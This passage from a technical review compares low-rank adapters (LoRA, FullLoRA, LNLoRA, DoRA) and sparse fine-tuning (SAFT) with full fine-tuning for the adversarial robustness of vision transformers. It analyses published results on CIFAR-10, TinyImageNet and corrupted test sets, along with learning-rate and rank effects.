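LoRA gave higher clean and robust accuracy than full fine-tuning on all three transformers, but lower on ResNet-18, a convolutional network. LoRA-FA stayed within two points of LoRA everywhere, so freezing A did little harm. Qi and colleagues' table doesn't fit well with their claim that LoRA improves both accuracies as models grow. ViT-T has fewer weights than ResNet-18 (7.4 million against 11.2 million) but gained the most robust accuracy of the four models. The adapter's share of the weights doesn't explain the pattern either, since it is about 5% for ResNet-18 and under 1% for ViT-L. Low-rank updates may suit convolutions poorly, but one convolutional network is weak evidence for that.

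There is good reason to doubt that these gains would hold against a stronger baseline. Full fine-tuning of ViT-B with TRADES on CIFAR-10 reached a clean accuracy of only 64.37% here, compared with 85.70% for Lv and colleagues and 86.24% for Wang and colleagues. Even the improved LoRA figure of 69.73% is far below those two results.

The robust accuracies are also strangely close to the clean ones. In this table, the robust accuracy of fully fine-tuned ViT-B is 92% of its clean accuracy, while the same ratio is 56% for Lv and colleagues and 48% for Wang and colleagues under AutoAttack. A weak attack, a small budget or a heavy TRADES penalty would have this effect, but Qi and colleagues name neither the attack nor the budget for this table. In their later federated tests, one baseline scores 39.25% on clean images and 42.50% under PGD. A worst-case attack could not raise accuracy, because leaving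 the image unchanged is always within the budget. The table shows LoRA beating one particular baseline, but it gives little evidence of how LoRA compares with a well-tuned one.

### The cost of robustness and the cost of the adapter

The adversarial objective, not the adapter, causes most of the drop in clean accuracy when a network is fine-tuned for robustness with LoRA. In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training every weight on adversarial images lowered clean accuracy by 15.8 points (98.65% to 82.83%), and using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning raised it by 1.3 points. The objective lowered clean accuracy by 40 points on TinyImageNet and by 12 points on ImageNet, where the adapter caused no measurable further drop.

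Adapters account for a larger share of the lost clean accuracy in Wang and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial objective lowered clean accuracy by 11.2 points and LoRA lowered it by another 5.5, a third of the total loss. LoRA's share was 13% on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

An ordinarily trained network scores 0% under AutoAttack in all three papers, so all robust accuracy comes from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, LoRA retained 94% of the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning in two of the papers (Yuan and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) and 97% in the third (Lv and colleagues). On the other datasets it retained between 82% and 89%, except on TinyImageNet in Wang and colleagues' paper, where it retained 33%.

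### Why the papers disagree

Published results differ even for full fine-tuning alone. Three papers that fully fine-tune ViT-B on CIFAR-10 report AutoAttack accuracies of 48.26%, 41.16% and 48.55%. This spread of more than seven points is over twice the largest gap that any of them attributes to LoRA on the same data. Lv and colleagues also get clean accuracy three points higher with full fine-tuning than Yuan and colleagues get with LoRA. The small gain in clean accuracy that Yuan and colleagues saw from LoRA may therefore only mean that their full fine-tuning could have been stronger.

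Random variation between runs is probably far too small to explain the difference between a gain of 1.3 points and a loss of 5.5. Yuan and colleagues trained FullLoRA, their variant of LoRA, five times on CIFAR-10 and found standard deviations of 0.20 points in clean accuracy and 0.09 under AutoAttack. They give no deviations for plain LoRA or full fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues give none at all, but LoRA would have to vary many times more than FullLoRA for chance to produce a difference that large.

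The test attack can't be responsible either, at least for the AutoAttack figures, because all three papers run AutoAttack at 8/255 and it has no settings to tune.

The weight counts rule out image and patch size as the explanation for CIFAR-10, even though a network that sees larger images has more detail to work with. A ViT-B has one trainable vector for each patch position, and its patch embedding grows with the patch, so the total number of weights depends slightly on both sizes. With 32 × 32 images, 4 × 4 patches and ten classes, the total is 85.15 million. Yuan and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both report exactly this total, and Wang and colleagues state that they use these sizes. With 224 × 224 images and 16 × 16 patches, the total would be 85.81 million, which is what Lv and colleagues report for Imagenette.

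### Does the loss explain it?

The training loss changes how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning, but the effect differs between papers. For each paper, the table shows how ViT-B's accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed when LoRA replaced full fine-tuning, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack. DKL is a recent loss built on a modified form of KL divergence.

| Loss | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
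|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | +1.28 / −3.13 | −5.53 / −2.53 | +0.65 / −1.30 |
| MART | +1.17 / −3.01 | −9.25 / −6.73 | −1.01 / +0.03 |
| TRADES | – | +0.02 / −3.38 | +0.67 / +0.98 |
| DKL | – | – | −1.66 / +1.19 |

The middle column shows that LoRA's drop in clean accuracy depends on the training objective. The drop disappears under TRADES, which includes a term for clean images, but nearly doubles under MART. The right-hand column is the best evidence that, with a suitable objective, LoRA can match full fine-tuning under AutoAttack or exceed it by a point.

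The loss can't explain why results differ between papers, so something else in the training set-ups must differ. Each row compares the same loss across papers, and the differences within a row are as large as those within a column. With TRADES, LoRA does slightly better than full fine-tuning in one paper and more than three points worse in another.

### The learning rate

The most promising candidate is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Yuan and colleagues use 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA, fifty times as much. Wang and colleagues state a single rate of 0.04 and give no separate one for LoRA in their main text or appendices. Lv and colleagues also state a single rate, 0.1.

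A short calculation shows why LoRA might need a much higher rate. All three groups use SGD, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W, and η for the learning rate. LoRA starts with B at zero, so A has no gradient at first and only B moves. If the program multiplies BA by a constant s, the first update changes the effective weights by

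$$\Delta W_{\text{full}}=-\eta\,G,\qquad \Delta W_{\text{LoRA}}=-\eta\,s^{2}\,G A^{\top}A$$

To first order, the loss then falls by η‖G‖² with full fine-tuning and by ηs²‖GAᵀ‖² with LoRA. Common LoRA programs draw the starting entries of A at random with variance 1/(3k), where k is the number of columns of W. On average, this gives

$$\frac{\text{first fall in loss with LoRA}}{\text{first fall in loss with full fine-tuning}}\approx s^{2}\,\frac{r}{3k}$$

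At rank 32, with k = 768 and s = 1, the ratio is 1/72, so LoRA would need a learning rate about 72 times as high to make the same progress on its first step. For the second feed-forward layer, where k is 3,072, the factor is 288. The fifty-fold difference that Yuan and colleagues chose is the right order of magnitude. A shared rate of 0.04 could leave LoRA badly undertrained.

The LoRA results of Wang and colleagues look much like undertraining. An adapter that has not moved far enough will fit the adversarial images poorly, which lowers both clean and robust accuracy when those images are the only training data. Under TRADES, a small update easily satisfies the clean term, so the shortfall should appear mainly in robust accuracy, and it does. A learning rate that suits full fine-tuning should also suit SAFT, their sparse method, because SAFT changes W directly. Undertraining may therefore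 also bias their comparison of SAFT and LoRA against LoRA.

The constant s complicates this. It is squared, so setting s = 8 multiplies LoRA's first step by 64 and nearly cancels the factor of 72. None of the three papers includes its value of s or how A was initialised. A large s could explain how Lv and colleagues got good results from LoRA at the same rate as full fine-tuning. The single rate used by Wang and colleagues may also have been adequate for this reason. The calculation covers only the first step, and a slow start need not prevent good results over 40 epochs.

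So the learning-rate explanation remains a conjecture. It would be easy to test by training LoRA at several rates in the program that Wang and colleagues used and checking whether the clean accuracy recovers. None of the three papers reports such a sweep.

Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained LoRA at the same rank, 32, on the same architecture and data, with almost the same number of trainable weights (4.72 million and 4.7 million). Yuan and colleagues lost no clean accuracy, so a rank-32 adapter can keep up with full fine-tuning on clean images. The 5.5 points that Wang and colleagues lost must therefore come at least partly from how they trained the adapter or from what they started with.

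### Other differences in training

It is also unclear how much the strength of the training attack affects these comparisons. Yuan and colleagues train with ten PGD steps, as do Lv and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many they use. In the federated experiments of Qi and colleagues, increasing the number of steps from 3 to 15 raised robust accuracy from 50.66% to 59.12% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.54% to 57.37%. Training with few steps could therefore explain why every robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 results of Wang and colleagues is low, but it wouldn't explain why LoRA lost clean accuracy relative to full fine-tuning, since both faced the same attack.

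The starting networks may also differ. Yuan and colleagues say they start from weights pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, as do Wang and colleagues. But with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, without attacks or adapters, Swin-B reached 97.88% for the first group and only 87.26% for the second, so the second group's Swin-B was at a disadvantage from the beginning. A frozen network with a small adapter is less able to make up for a poor start than a network that can change every weight. This fits the larger gap for Swin-B in the second group's results (6.07 against 3.49), but nobody has isolated the effect.

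Lv and colleagues may have found the smallest gap partly because their adapter was larger. They report rank 16 and 9.36 million trainable weights, but in the standard placement rank 16 has only 2.36 million, and rank 64 would come close to their figure. Either the rank was higher than stated or they trained other parts of the network too. Either way, their LoRA had about twice as many trainable weights as the other two groups', and a larger adapter usually recovers some robustness.

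### TinyImageNet

The two papers disagree most strikingly on TinyImageNet, where LoRA's AutoAttack accuracy is 18.42% in one and 4.89% in the other. Wang and colleagues call their result a collapse and suggest that low-rank updates become increasingly inadequate as the task differs more from the pre-training data.

The datasets don't fit that explanation well. TinyImageNet's images come from ImageNet, which was used for pre-training, and differ from it mainly in resolution. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 don't come from ImageNet, yet LoRA lost fewer than three points of robust accuracy on them in the same paper. The results of Yuan and colleagues show no such trend either. Their gap is smaller on TinyImageNet (3.65 points) than on CIFAR-100 (4.96), and it is largest on Imagenette (7.60), which also comes from ImageNet and has only ten classes.

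Image size is a less likely explanation than it first appears. Wang and colleagues use 64 × 64 images in 8 × 8 patches, which gives 64 patches. Yuan and colleagues say that they enlarge TinyImageNet to 224 pixels, which would give 196 patches of 16 × 16, but their training times cast doubt on this. Full fine-tuning took 11.17 hours on CIFAR-10 and 22.96 hours on TinyImageNet, which has twice as many training images, so the time per image was about the same. With three times as many patches, each TinyImageNet image should have taken roughly three times as long. The two groups therefore probably used a similar number of patches, although the timings can't confirm the resolution.

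The models also trade off clean and robust accuracy differently. Even with full fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' model has 14 points more clean accuracy than Yuan and colleagues' (58.82% against 44.79%) and 7 points less robust accuracy (14.92% against 22.07%). Wang and colleagues' training evidently favoured robustness less on this dataset. Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA kept most of the clean accuracy but lost two thirds of the robust accuracy. Training that changed the adapter too little would have this effect, which again points to the learning rate, but a limit on what the adapter can express could produce a similar result.

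The result of Yuan and colleagues counts against the second possibility, because their rank-32 LoRA reached nearly four times the robust accuracy on the same task. Rank 32 does not by itself cause a collapse on TinyImageNet. Finding the cause would take a sweep over learning rates with the same code and starting weights. Until then, 4.89% is better read as the result of one training recipe than as a measure of what LoRA can do.

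### Other attacks

High accuracy under a gradient attack can be misleading if the network merely makes its gradients useless to the attacker. Yuan and colleagues tested for this on CIFAR-10 with two further attacks. ZOO estimates gradients by querying the network's outputs instead of using the network's own gradients. If a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, BPDA replaces that step with a smooth approximation.

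| Network | ZOO, full → LoRA | BPDA, full → LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 61.38 → 56.79 | 49.63 → 45.71 |
| ViT-S | 58.34 → 52.68 | 46.92 → 42.67 |
| Swin-B | 58.76 → 54.62 | 46.98 → 43.84 |

LoRA on ViT-B keeps 56.79% accuracy under ZOO and 49.96% under PGD-20. If its robustness came from useless gradients, ZOO should do more damage than the gradient attacks, because it doesn't use the model's gradients. ZOO does work against the ordinarily trained ViT-B, whose accuracy falls to 1.32%. However, ZOO's strength depends on how many queries it may make, and Yuan and colleagues don't report that number. The BPDA result is less informative, because a vision transformer has no non-differentiable step for BPDA to replace, which makes it just another gradient attack.

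The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA is three to six points in every cell, similar to the gap under AutoAttack, so it is unlikely to be specific to one attack. These results don't show how either method performs against larger perturbations, since none of the three papers reports AutoAttack results at a budget other than 8/255.

### Shifted data

The comparison changes when test images differ from the training set, as some of the images a deployed classifier receives will. Wang and colleagues tested their ViT-B models on several shifted test sets. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, and the CINIC-10 images are ImageNet photographs of those classes. The sets whose names end in "-C" contain the original test images after 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, applied at the highest of five severities.

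| Test images | No attack, full → LoRA | PGD-20, full → LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 85.04 → 79.51 | 43.60 → 41.58 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 72.80 → 66.50 | 25.05 → 27.10 |
| CINIC-10 (from ImageNet) | 60.62 → 56.77 | 22.54 → 23.32 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 69.58 → 65.50 | 25.21 → 26.79 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 43.81 → 41.80 | 11.37 → 11.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 19.50 → 16.99 | 2.57 → 0.88 |

Both methods lose a lot of robust accuracy on shifted test sets, but full fine-tuning loses more. On CIFAR-10.1, robust accuracy falls by 18.6 points with full fine-tuning and 14.5 with LoRA, which puts LoRA ahead. LoRA has higher robust accuracy on four of the five shifted sets, although full fine-tuning was ahead on the original CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

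One possible reason is overfitting. When every weight can change, a network may learn to resist attacks on its training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation for cases where SAFT beats full fine-tuning. It would also apply to LoRA, but they don't test it for either method. The lead is also small, at most about two points. Judging by the reported accuracies, the CIFAR-10.1 test set has only 2,000 images, so each figure on it has a sampling error of about one point. The attack was PGD-20, and AutoAttack might narrow the difference.

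Adversarial fine-tuning against worst-case changes of up to 8/255 per colour value did not help the network classify images with corruptions such as blur or noise, whether the fine-tuning was full or used LoRA. Averaged over all kinds and severities of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, with no attacker involved, the ordinarily trained network scored 86.81%, full adversarial fine-tuning 76.16% and LoRA 70.73%. The adversarially fine-tuned networks were already less accurate on clean images, but corruption also reduced their accuracy by a slightly larger fraction (10.5% for full fine-tuning and 11.0% for LoRA, against 9.8% for the ordinary network).

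Training on corruptions has a similarly narrow effect. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned an ImageNet ViT-B on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but they use no adapters and no attack that searches for the worst change to each image. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It barely changed accuracy on noisy images, and training on noise did not improve accuracy on blurred ones. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed with either corruption. With 1,000 test images per condition, a gain of a point or two on the other corruption could have gone unnoticed, but there was no gain close to the ten points seen on blur.

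Gao and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the correct class became the leading candidate in an earlier layer, more clearly for blur than for noise. They then compared each image with its blurred copy using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The two were about as similar in the fine-tuned network as in the original. The fine-tuned network had become better at classifying blurred images without any marked change in how it represented them.

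## What limits the robustness of a low-rank update?

A low-rank adapter could fall short of full fine-tuning because its rank is too small, because it sits in the wrong layers, or because robustness needs a kind of weight change that no low-rank matrix can represent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the choice of layers, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to the low-rank form. The experiments so far better support the first view. On CIFAR-10, adding adapters in two more places and an extra normalisation closed more than half of LoRA's robustness gap, while doubling the rank from 32 to 64 closed almost none of it. The evidence against the low-rank form comes from a comparison in which LoRA may have been trained too slowly.

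### Rank

Linear algebra limits how closely an adapter can copy full fine-tuning. Let ΔW be the change that full fine-tuning makes to one weight matrix, and σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … its singular values, which measure how strongly the change acts along each of its independent directions. The best product BA of rank r misses ΔW by

$$\min_{B,A}\|\Delta W-BA\|_F^2=\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2$$

where the left side adds up the squared errors over all entries. If the first few singular values dominate, a small rank loses little. If they are all about equal, rank 32 captures only 32/768 of the squared change to an attention projection, or 4%. Yuan, Wang and Qi and their colleagues don't report singular values for an adversarially fine-tuned network, so their papers leave open which case applies. An adapter might also reach the same robustness through a different change.

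Yuan and colleagues varied the rank of FullLoRA, their extended adapter, on ViT-B and CIFAR-10:

| Rank | Trainable weights | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Robustness gap (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 M | 84.52 | 49.26 | 45.10 | 3.16 |
| 16 | 2.46 M | 85.93 | 50.33 | 45.82 | 2.44 |
| 32 | 4.85 M | 87.12 | 51.38 | 46.94 | 1.32 |
| 64 | 9.62 M | 86.82 | 51.50 | 47.12 | 1.14 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 M | 82.83 | 52.85 | 48.26 | – |

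Raising the rank from 8 to 32 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.84 points, many times the standard deviation of 0.09 between repeated runs at rank 32. Raising it from 32 to 64 added 0.18 points, which could be chance. Higher rank therefore helped up to about 32, but it seems unlikely to close the last point or so of the gap on its own.

Some of the gain may come from faster learning. Yuan and colleagues give one learning rate for FullLoRA. By the estimate in the previous section, LoRA's progress in its first step is proportional to s²r, where s is the constant that multiplies BA. If s was the same for both ranks, the rank-8 adapter started out learning a quarter as fast as the rank-32 one.

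Rank can matter even less in ordinary fine-tuning. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) adapted a ViT-L to acoustic data, with three training runs per rank, and found no difference between rank 4 (0.79 million trainable weights) and rank 64 (12.58 million). An earlier conclusion, drawn from single runs, did not hold when the runs were repeated, which is a reason for caution about any sweep that runs each rank only once.

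Qi and colleagues tested ranks 1 to 8, and the FullLoRA sweep starts at rank 8. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

| Rank | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.25 / 55.56 | 52.86 / 43.77 | 79.67 / 72.68 | 27.49 / 27.01 |
| 2 | 59.53 / 57.58 | 53.21 / 44.58 | 81.26 / 73.54 | 28.15 / 27.04 |
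| 4 | 60.83 / 57.52 | 52.13 / 44.07 | 81.54 / 73.92 | 27.93 / 27.77 |
| 8 | 59.81 / 57.13 | 52.53 / 44.89 | 80.74 / 73.88 | 28.13 / 27.55 |

Rank 1 gives the lowest robust accuracy on all four datasets, by as much as two points. From rank 2 to rank 8, robust accuracy varies by less than a point on each.

This is consistent with the gains that Yuan and colleagues found, because the set-up hides the effect of rank in two ways. First, fifteen clients each train on their own share of the data, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 60%, so something other than rank is probably limiting the models. Lorica also has a second phase, which merges the adapter into the network, fully unfreezes selected layers and trains them on clean images, so the final change in those layers can have any rank. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA-FA restricts what training can change, and that this may reduce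 robustness when the data differ strongly between clients or from the pre-training data. They suggest letting the rank vary from layer to layer.

Adapter size may also explain part of LoRA's large gap (5.56 points) on ViT-S in Wang and colleagues' results. They state a rank of 32, which would require 2.36 million weights on their ViT-S in the standard placement, but they report 1.1 million. Either the rank was lower on that model or some layers had no adapter.

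### Placement and normalisation

Yuan and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks and compared the average absolute values of the two models' parameters, block by block. The scale α and shift β of the layer normalisations differed most. Standard LoRA freezes both, and they argue that low-rank matrices elsewhere can't easily compensate.

A short calculation supports them. A layer normalisation passes α⊙x̂ + β to the next layer, where x̂ is the rescaled vector and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Changing α by Δα changes the next layer's output by

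$$W\,\mathrm{diag}(\Delta\alpha)\,\hat{x}$$

If every entry of α changes, the matrix W diag(Δα) usually has full rank, even though only 768 numbers have changed. A rank-32 adapter can't reproduce that matrix.

The normalisations may matter less than the comparison suggests. An average absolute value stays the same if training rearranges a matrix without making its entries larger, so the weight matrices may have changed more than the comparison shows. Also, when Yuan and colleagues trained only the layer normalisations, the network reached just 35.64% clean accuracy and 20.97% under AutoAttack.

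Their remedy, the LNLoRA module BA·LN(x), gives the adapter a normalisation with its own scale and shift. FullLoRA uses this module throughout, including on the patch embedding and the classification head. The ablation on ViT-B and CIFAR-10, at rank 32, adds the pieces separately:

| Adapters | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 84.11 | 49.96 | 45.13 |
| + head | 84.36 | 50.31 | 45.59 |
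| + patch embedding | 84.21 | 50.49 | 45.67 |
| + both | 85.55 | 50.83 | 46.26 |
| + both, with normalisation (FullLoRA) | 87.12 | 51.38 | 46.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.83 | 52.85 | 48.26 |

The two extra adapters recover 1.13 of the 3.13 points that LoRA loses under AutoAttack, with about 0.05 million more weights. The normalisation recovers another 0.68 points and accounts for about half of the gain in clean accuracy. The placement of the weights matters more here than their number, since FullLoRA at rank 8 is as robust as standard LoRA at rank 32 with about a quarter of the weights.

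The head's weight matrix has 7,680 entries, and a rank-32 adapter for it has 24,896, so training the head directly would train fewer parameters and be less restrictive. Standard LoRA may not have trained the head. On CIFAR-100, a trainable head would raise LoRA's count of trainable parameters from 4.72 to 4.80 million, but Yuan and colleagues report 4.72 million. Either they left the head out of the count or LoRA used a frozen, randomly initialised head, which would make it an unfairly weak baseline. The ablation suggests that the harm was small, since an adapter on the head alone added less than half a point.

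With standard adversarial training, FullLoRA also beat LoRA under AutoAttack on the other two networks and the other four datasets, by 1.1 points (Swin-B on CIFAR-10) to 4.0 points (ViT-B on Imagenette). It remained 1.3 to 3.6 points behind full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the extra robustness came with a drop in clean accuracy from 63.91% to 61.23%.

It is less clear that LNLoRA works for the reason given. The extra normalisation is inside the adapter, so its effect must still pass through the r numbers that A produces, and it can't reproduce a changed normalisation on the frozen path. It does provide a trainable shift and a rescaled input, and the rescaling also changes how fast the adapter learns.

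As a second piece of evidence, Yuan and colleagues report that FullLoRA's parameters end up closer than LoRA's to those of the fully fine-tuned network. To measure this, they fold the module's normalisation weights into the network's own layer normalisations. But that changes what the frozen path computes, so they measured the distance for a different network from the one they tested.

A more direct remedy would be to train the original layer normalisations alongside ordinary LoRA. That would add about 0.04 million trainable weights, and the adapter could still be merged into W after training, unlike FullLoRA's. Yuan and colleagues don't report this combination.

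### A rerun with little gain

When Wang and colleagues ran LNLoRA themselves, it barely improved on LoRA. Under AutoAttack it gained 0.44 points with ViT-B on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on TinyImageNet. It made no difference with Swin-B, and with the TRADES and MART losses it did 0.6 to 0.7 points worse than LoRA.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether they also put adapters on the patch embedding and the head. They call their method LNLoRA, the name of the module rather than the whole framework, which suggests the standard placement. The size they report, 4.8 million weights, doesn't settle the question, because the module would take about 4.80 million in the standard placement and 4.85 million with the extra adapters. Since the rerun may not have tested the whole framework, it shouldn't count as a failed replication of FullLoRA.

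If they tested only the module, their gain of 0.44 points on CIFAR-10 is not far from the 0.68 in the ablation. But the clean accuracy results conflict, with a gain of 0.08 points in one paper and 1.57 in the other. The learning rate could again be responsible. If the adapters hardly changed at the much lower rate that Wang and colleagues state, the design of the adapters would hardly matter.

### Training a few of the original weights

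Wang and colleagues studied gradients to find what limits the robustness of low-rank updates. They fine-tuned every weight of ViT-B on adversarial CIFAR-10 images and summed each weight's absolute gradient over training, a total they call its saliency. The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of all saliency, and the bottom half for almost none. The top 5% accounted for 62% on CIFAR-100 and 64% on TinyImageNet, but only 43% in a convolutional network, ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weight changes needed for robustness are sparse rather than low-rank.

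Their method, SAFT, trains only the weights with high saliency:

1. Run one epoch of adversarial training from the pre-trained network and compute for each weight θᵢ the average size of its gradient on the adversarial images x + δ:

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\big|\Big]$$

2. Set a mask m to 1 for the weights with the highest scores, by default the top 5%, and to 0 for the rest. Only the attention and feed-forward matrices are eligible.
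3. Fine-tune with the mask applied to every update, so that the other weights keep their pre-trained values:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t-\eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^t)\big)$$

Nothing needs merging afterwards, because SAFT adds no weights. (The reported number of trained weights in ViT-B is 3.1 million. Five per cent of the eligible matrices would be 4.2 million, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

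The table compares the methods under AutoAttack. The last column gives clean accuracy for SAFT and full fine-tuning. The results in the first five rows come from training on adversarial images alone.

| Setting | LoRA | LNLoRA | SAFT | Full | Clean, SAFT / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 38.63 | 39.07 | 41.61 | 41.16 | 82.55 / 85.04 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 34.97 | 35.36 | 38.47 | 40.53 | 78.13 / 83.09 |
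| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 29.85 | 29.84 | 33.20 | 35.92 | 67.37 / 72.00 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 19.76 | 19.80 | 21.80 | 22.58 | 62.60 / 64.14 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 4.89 | 5.73 | 14.34 | 14.92 | 54.40 / 58.82 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 38.00 | 37.38 | 41.04 | 41.38 | 87.00 / 86.24 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10, MART | 38.00 | 37.31 | 40.50 | 44.73 | 70.68 / 75.91 |

SAFT is more robust than LoRA in every row, with fewer trainable weights. It beats full fine-tuning only in the first row, by less than half a point. Wang and colleagues say SAFT trails full fine-tuning by about 1% on ViT-S and Swin-B, but under AutoAttack the gap is 2.1 points on ViT-S and 2.7 on Swin-B.

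These results also weaken the explanation based on normalisation. SAFT leaves the layer normalisations and the patch embedding frozen, yet on ViT-B it matches the robustness of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Freezing those layers therefore does not alone explain LoRA's lower robustness in these experiments.

Selecting very few weights is enough to get most of this robustness. With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got 40.82% accuracy under AutoAttack by selecting 1% of the weights, 41.20% with 3%, 41.61% with 5% and 41.68% with 7%. The 1% result is within sampling error of the result for full fine-tuning. Clean accuracy rose only from 81.51% to 82.66% over the same range, compared with 85.04% for full fine-tuning.

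### Are these weights special to robustness?

To find out whether the network depends on the high-saliency weights, Wang and colleagues set some of the weights in the fully fine-tuned ViT-B to zero and tested it again without further training:

| Weights set to zero | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 43.60 |
| Random 5% | 81.83 | 39.48 |
| Top 5% by saliency | 29.82 | 3.70 |
| Random 10% | 66.46 | 32.18 |
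| Top 10% by saliency | 24.35 | 4.75 |

The network depends on these weights for clean images as well as adversarial ones. Zeroing a weight removes its pre-trained value along with whatever fine-tuning added. Weights that receive large inputs tend to have large gradients, and zeroing them disturbs the output most, with or without an attack. Resetting the weights to their pre-trained values would isolate the contribution of adversarial fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues don't report that test.

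Robust accuracy fell by a larger fraction than clean accuracy (92% against 65%), but other kinds of damage have the same effect. Zeroing the 5% of weights with the largest values in a network trained with SAFT reduced clean accuracy by 24% and robust accuracy by 58%.

Their other checks are more persuasive. The selected weights hardly depend on the attack: masks computed with PGD-20, PGD-100, CW and AutoAttack shared 83% to 92% of their weights. The mask does depend on there being an attack, since saliency computed on clean images picked out a set that shared only 31% of its weights with SAFT's. Wang and colleagues then trained a separate network on each selection, with the same schedule:

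| The 5% of weights trained | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest pre-trained values | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Highest saliency on clean images | 54.33 | 25.36 |
| Highest saliency on adversarial images (SAFT) | 82.55 | 44.41 |

### Do concentrated gradients rule out a low-rank update?

An update concentrated in a few entries of a weight matrix can have either low or high rank. If about 22% of the entries in each of two vectors are large, their outer product has its largest values in about 5% of its entries, and it has rank 1. A 768 × 768 identity matrix is far sparser, with only 0.13% of its entries different from zero, yet it has full rank, and the best rank-32 approximation captures only 4% of it. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of outer products of output gradients and inputs, so its large entries may well cluster in certain rows and columns, which would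 favour a low rank. Wang and colleagues don't report where in the matrices the selected weights lie.

Concentrated gradients are also common without an attack. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 1% of the gradient's components accounted for 99% of its norm in ordinary fine-tuning of pre-trained language models. LoRA often works well on such models. The gradients of an adapter's own weights can also be concentrated. In the LoRA and prefix-tuning experiments of *5% > 100%* (2026), which adapted models to tasks with images and text, the top 5% of trainable parameters supplied over 60% of the total gradient.

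Wang and colleagues' comparison with DoRA bears more directly on low rank. DoRA is a LoRA variant that splits each weight matrix into directions and lengths, and applies the low-rank update to the directions while training the lengths separately. With one length mⱼ per column, the new matrix is

$$W'=(W+BA)\,\mathrm{diag}(c),\qquad c_j=\frac{m_j}{\|(W+BA)_j\|}$$

With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, DoRA reached 80.16% clean accuracy and 40.29% under AutoAttack, closing about two thirds of LoRA's robustness gap. DoRA still trailed SAFT, and its update to the weight directions has rank r, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the low-rank constraint itself limits robustness.

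But DoRA's total change is not low-rank:

$$W'-W=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(c)-I\big)+BA\,\mathrm{diag}(c)$$

The first term usually has full rank. Rescaling a column of W has the same effect as rescaling the matching entry of the layer's input, as a trainable normalisation scale would. Some implementations use one length per row, which rescales the outputs instead. DoRA's gain therefore fits the idea that LoRA lacks a full-rank adjustment with few parameters, and it suggests that a rank-32 update may be nearly sufficient with that adjustment. Unlike FullLoRA, DoRA leaves a single ordinary matrix after training.

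### Capacity or speed?

Differences in training speed could produce much of SAFT's advantage. If SGD trains only a set S of weights, its first step lowers the loss by approximately

$$\eta\sum_{i\in S}G_i^2$$

where Gᵢ is the gradient of weight i. SAFT picks the weights with the largest average gradients, which are roughly the ones that make this sum as large as possible. If the first gradient is as concentrated as the saliency, SAFT starts at least two thirds as fast as full fine-tuning, while a random 5% starts at a twentieth of the speed. By the earlier estimate, LoRA with s = 1 starts at about 1/72. At a shared learning rate, LoRA and the random selection would then fall far behind.

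The poor result for random weights seems to come from slow training. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, Aurora reached 76.09% clean accuracy while training only 0.09 million weights, so a random selection of millions of weights probably has enough capacity to exceed 52%. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) reports that random selection performs well in ordinary fine-tuning of language models. It attributes LoRA's success to training few weights on limited data, not to the updates being low-rank.

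Learning speed doesn't explain everything. Nearly a third of the weights chosen on clean images are also in SAFT's mask, so training them should have been reasonably fast, yet that selection finished 28 points behind SAFT in clean accuracy. A low rank may also limit performance in other settings. *Sparse Matrix in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (He, Jiang and Li, 2024) found that LoRA and DoRA tend to level off and then get worse as trainable weights are added, while the paper's own method, which trains the blocks of each matrix with the largest gradients, does not.

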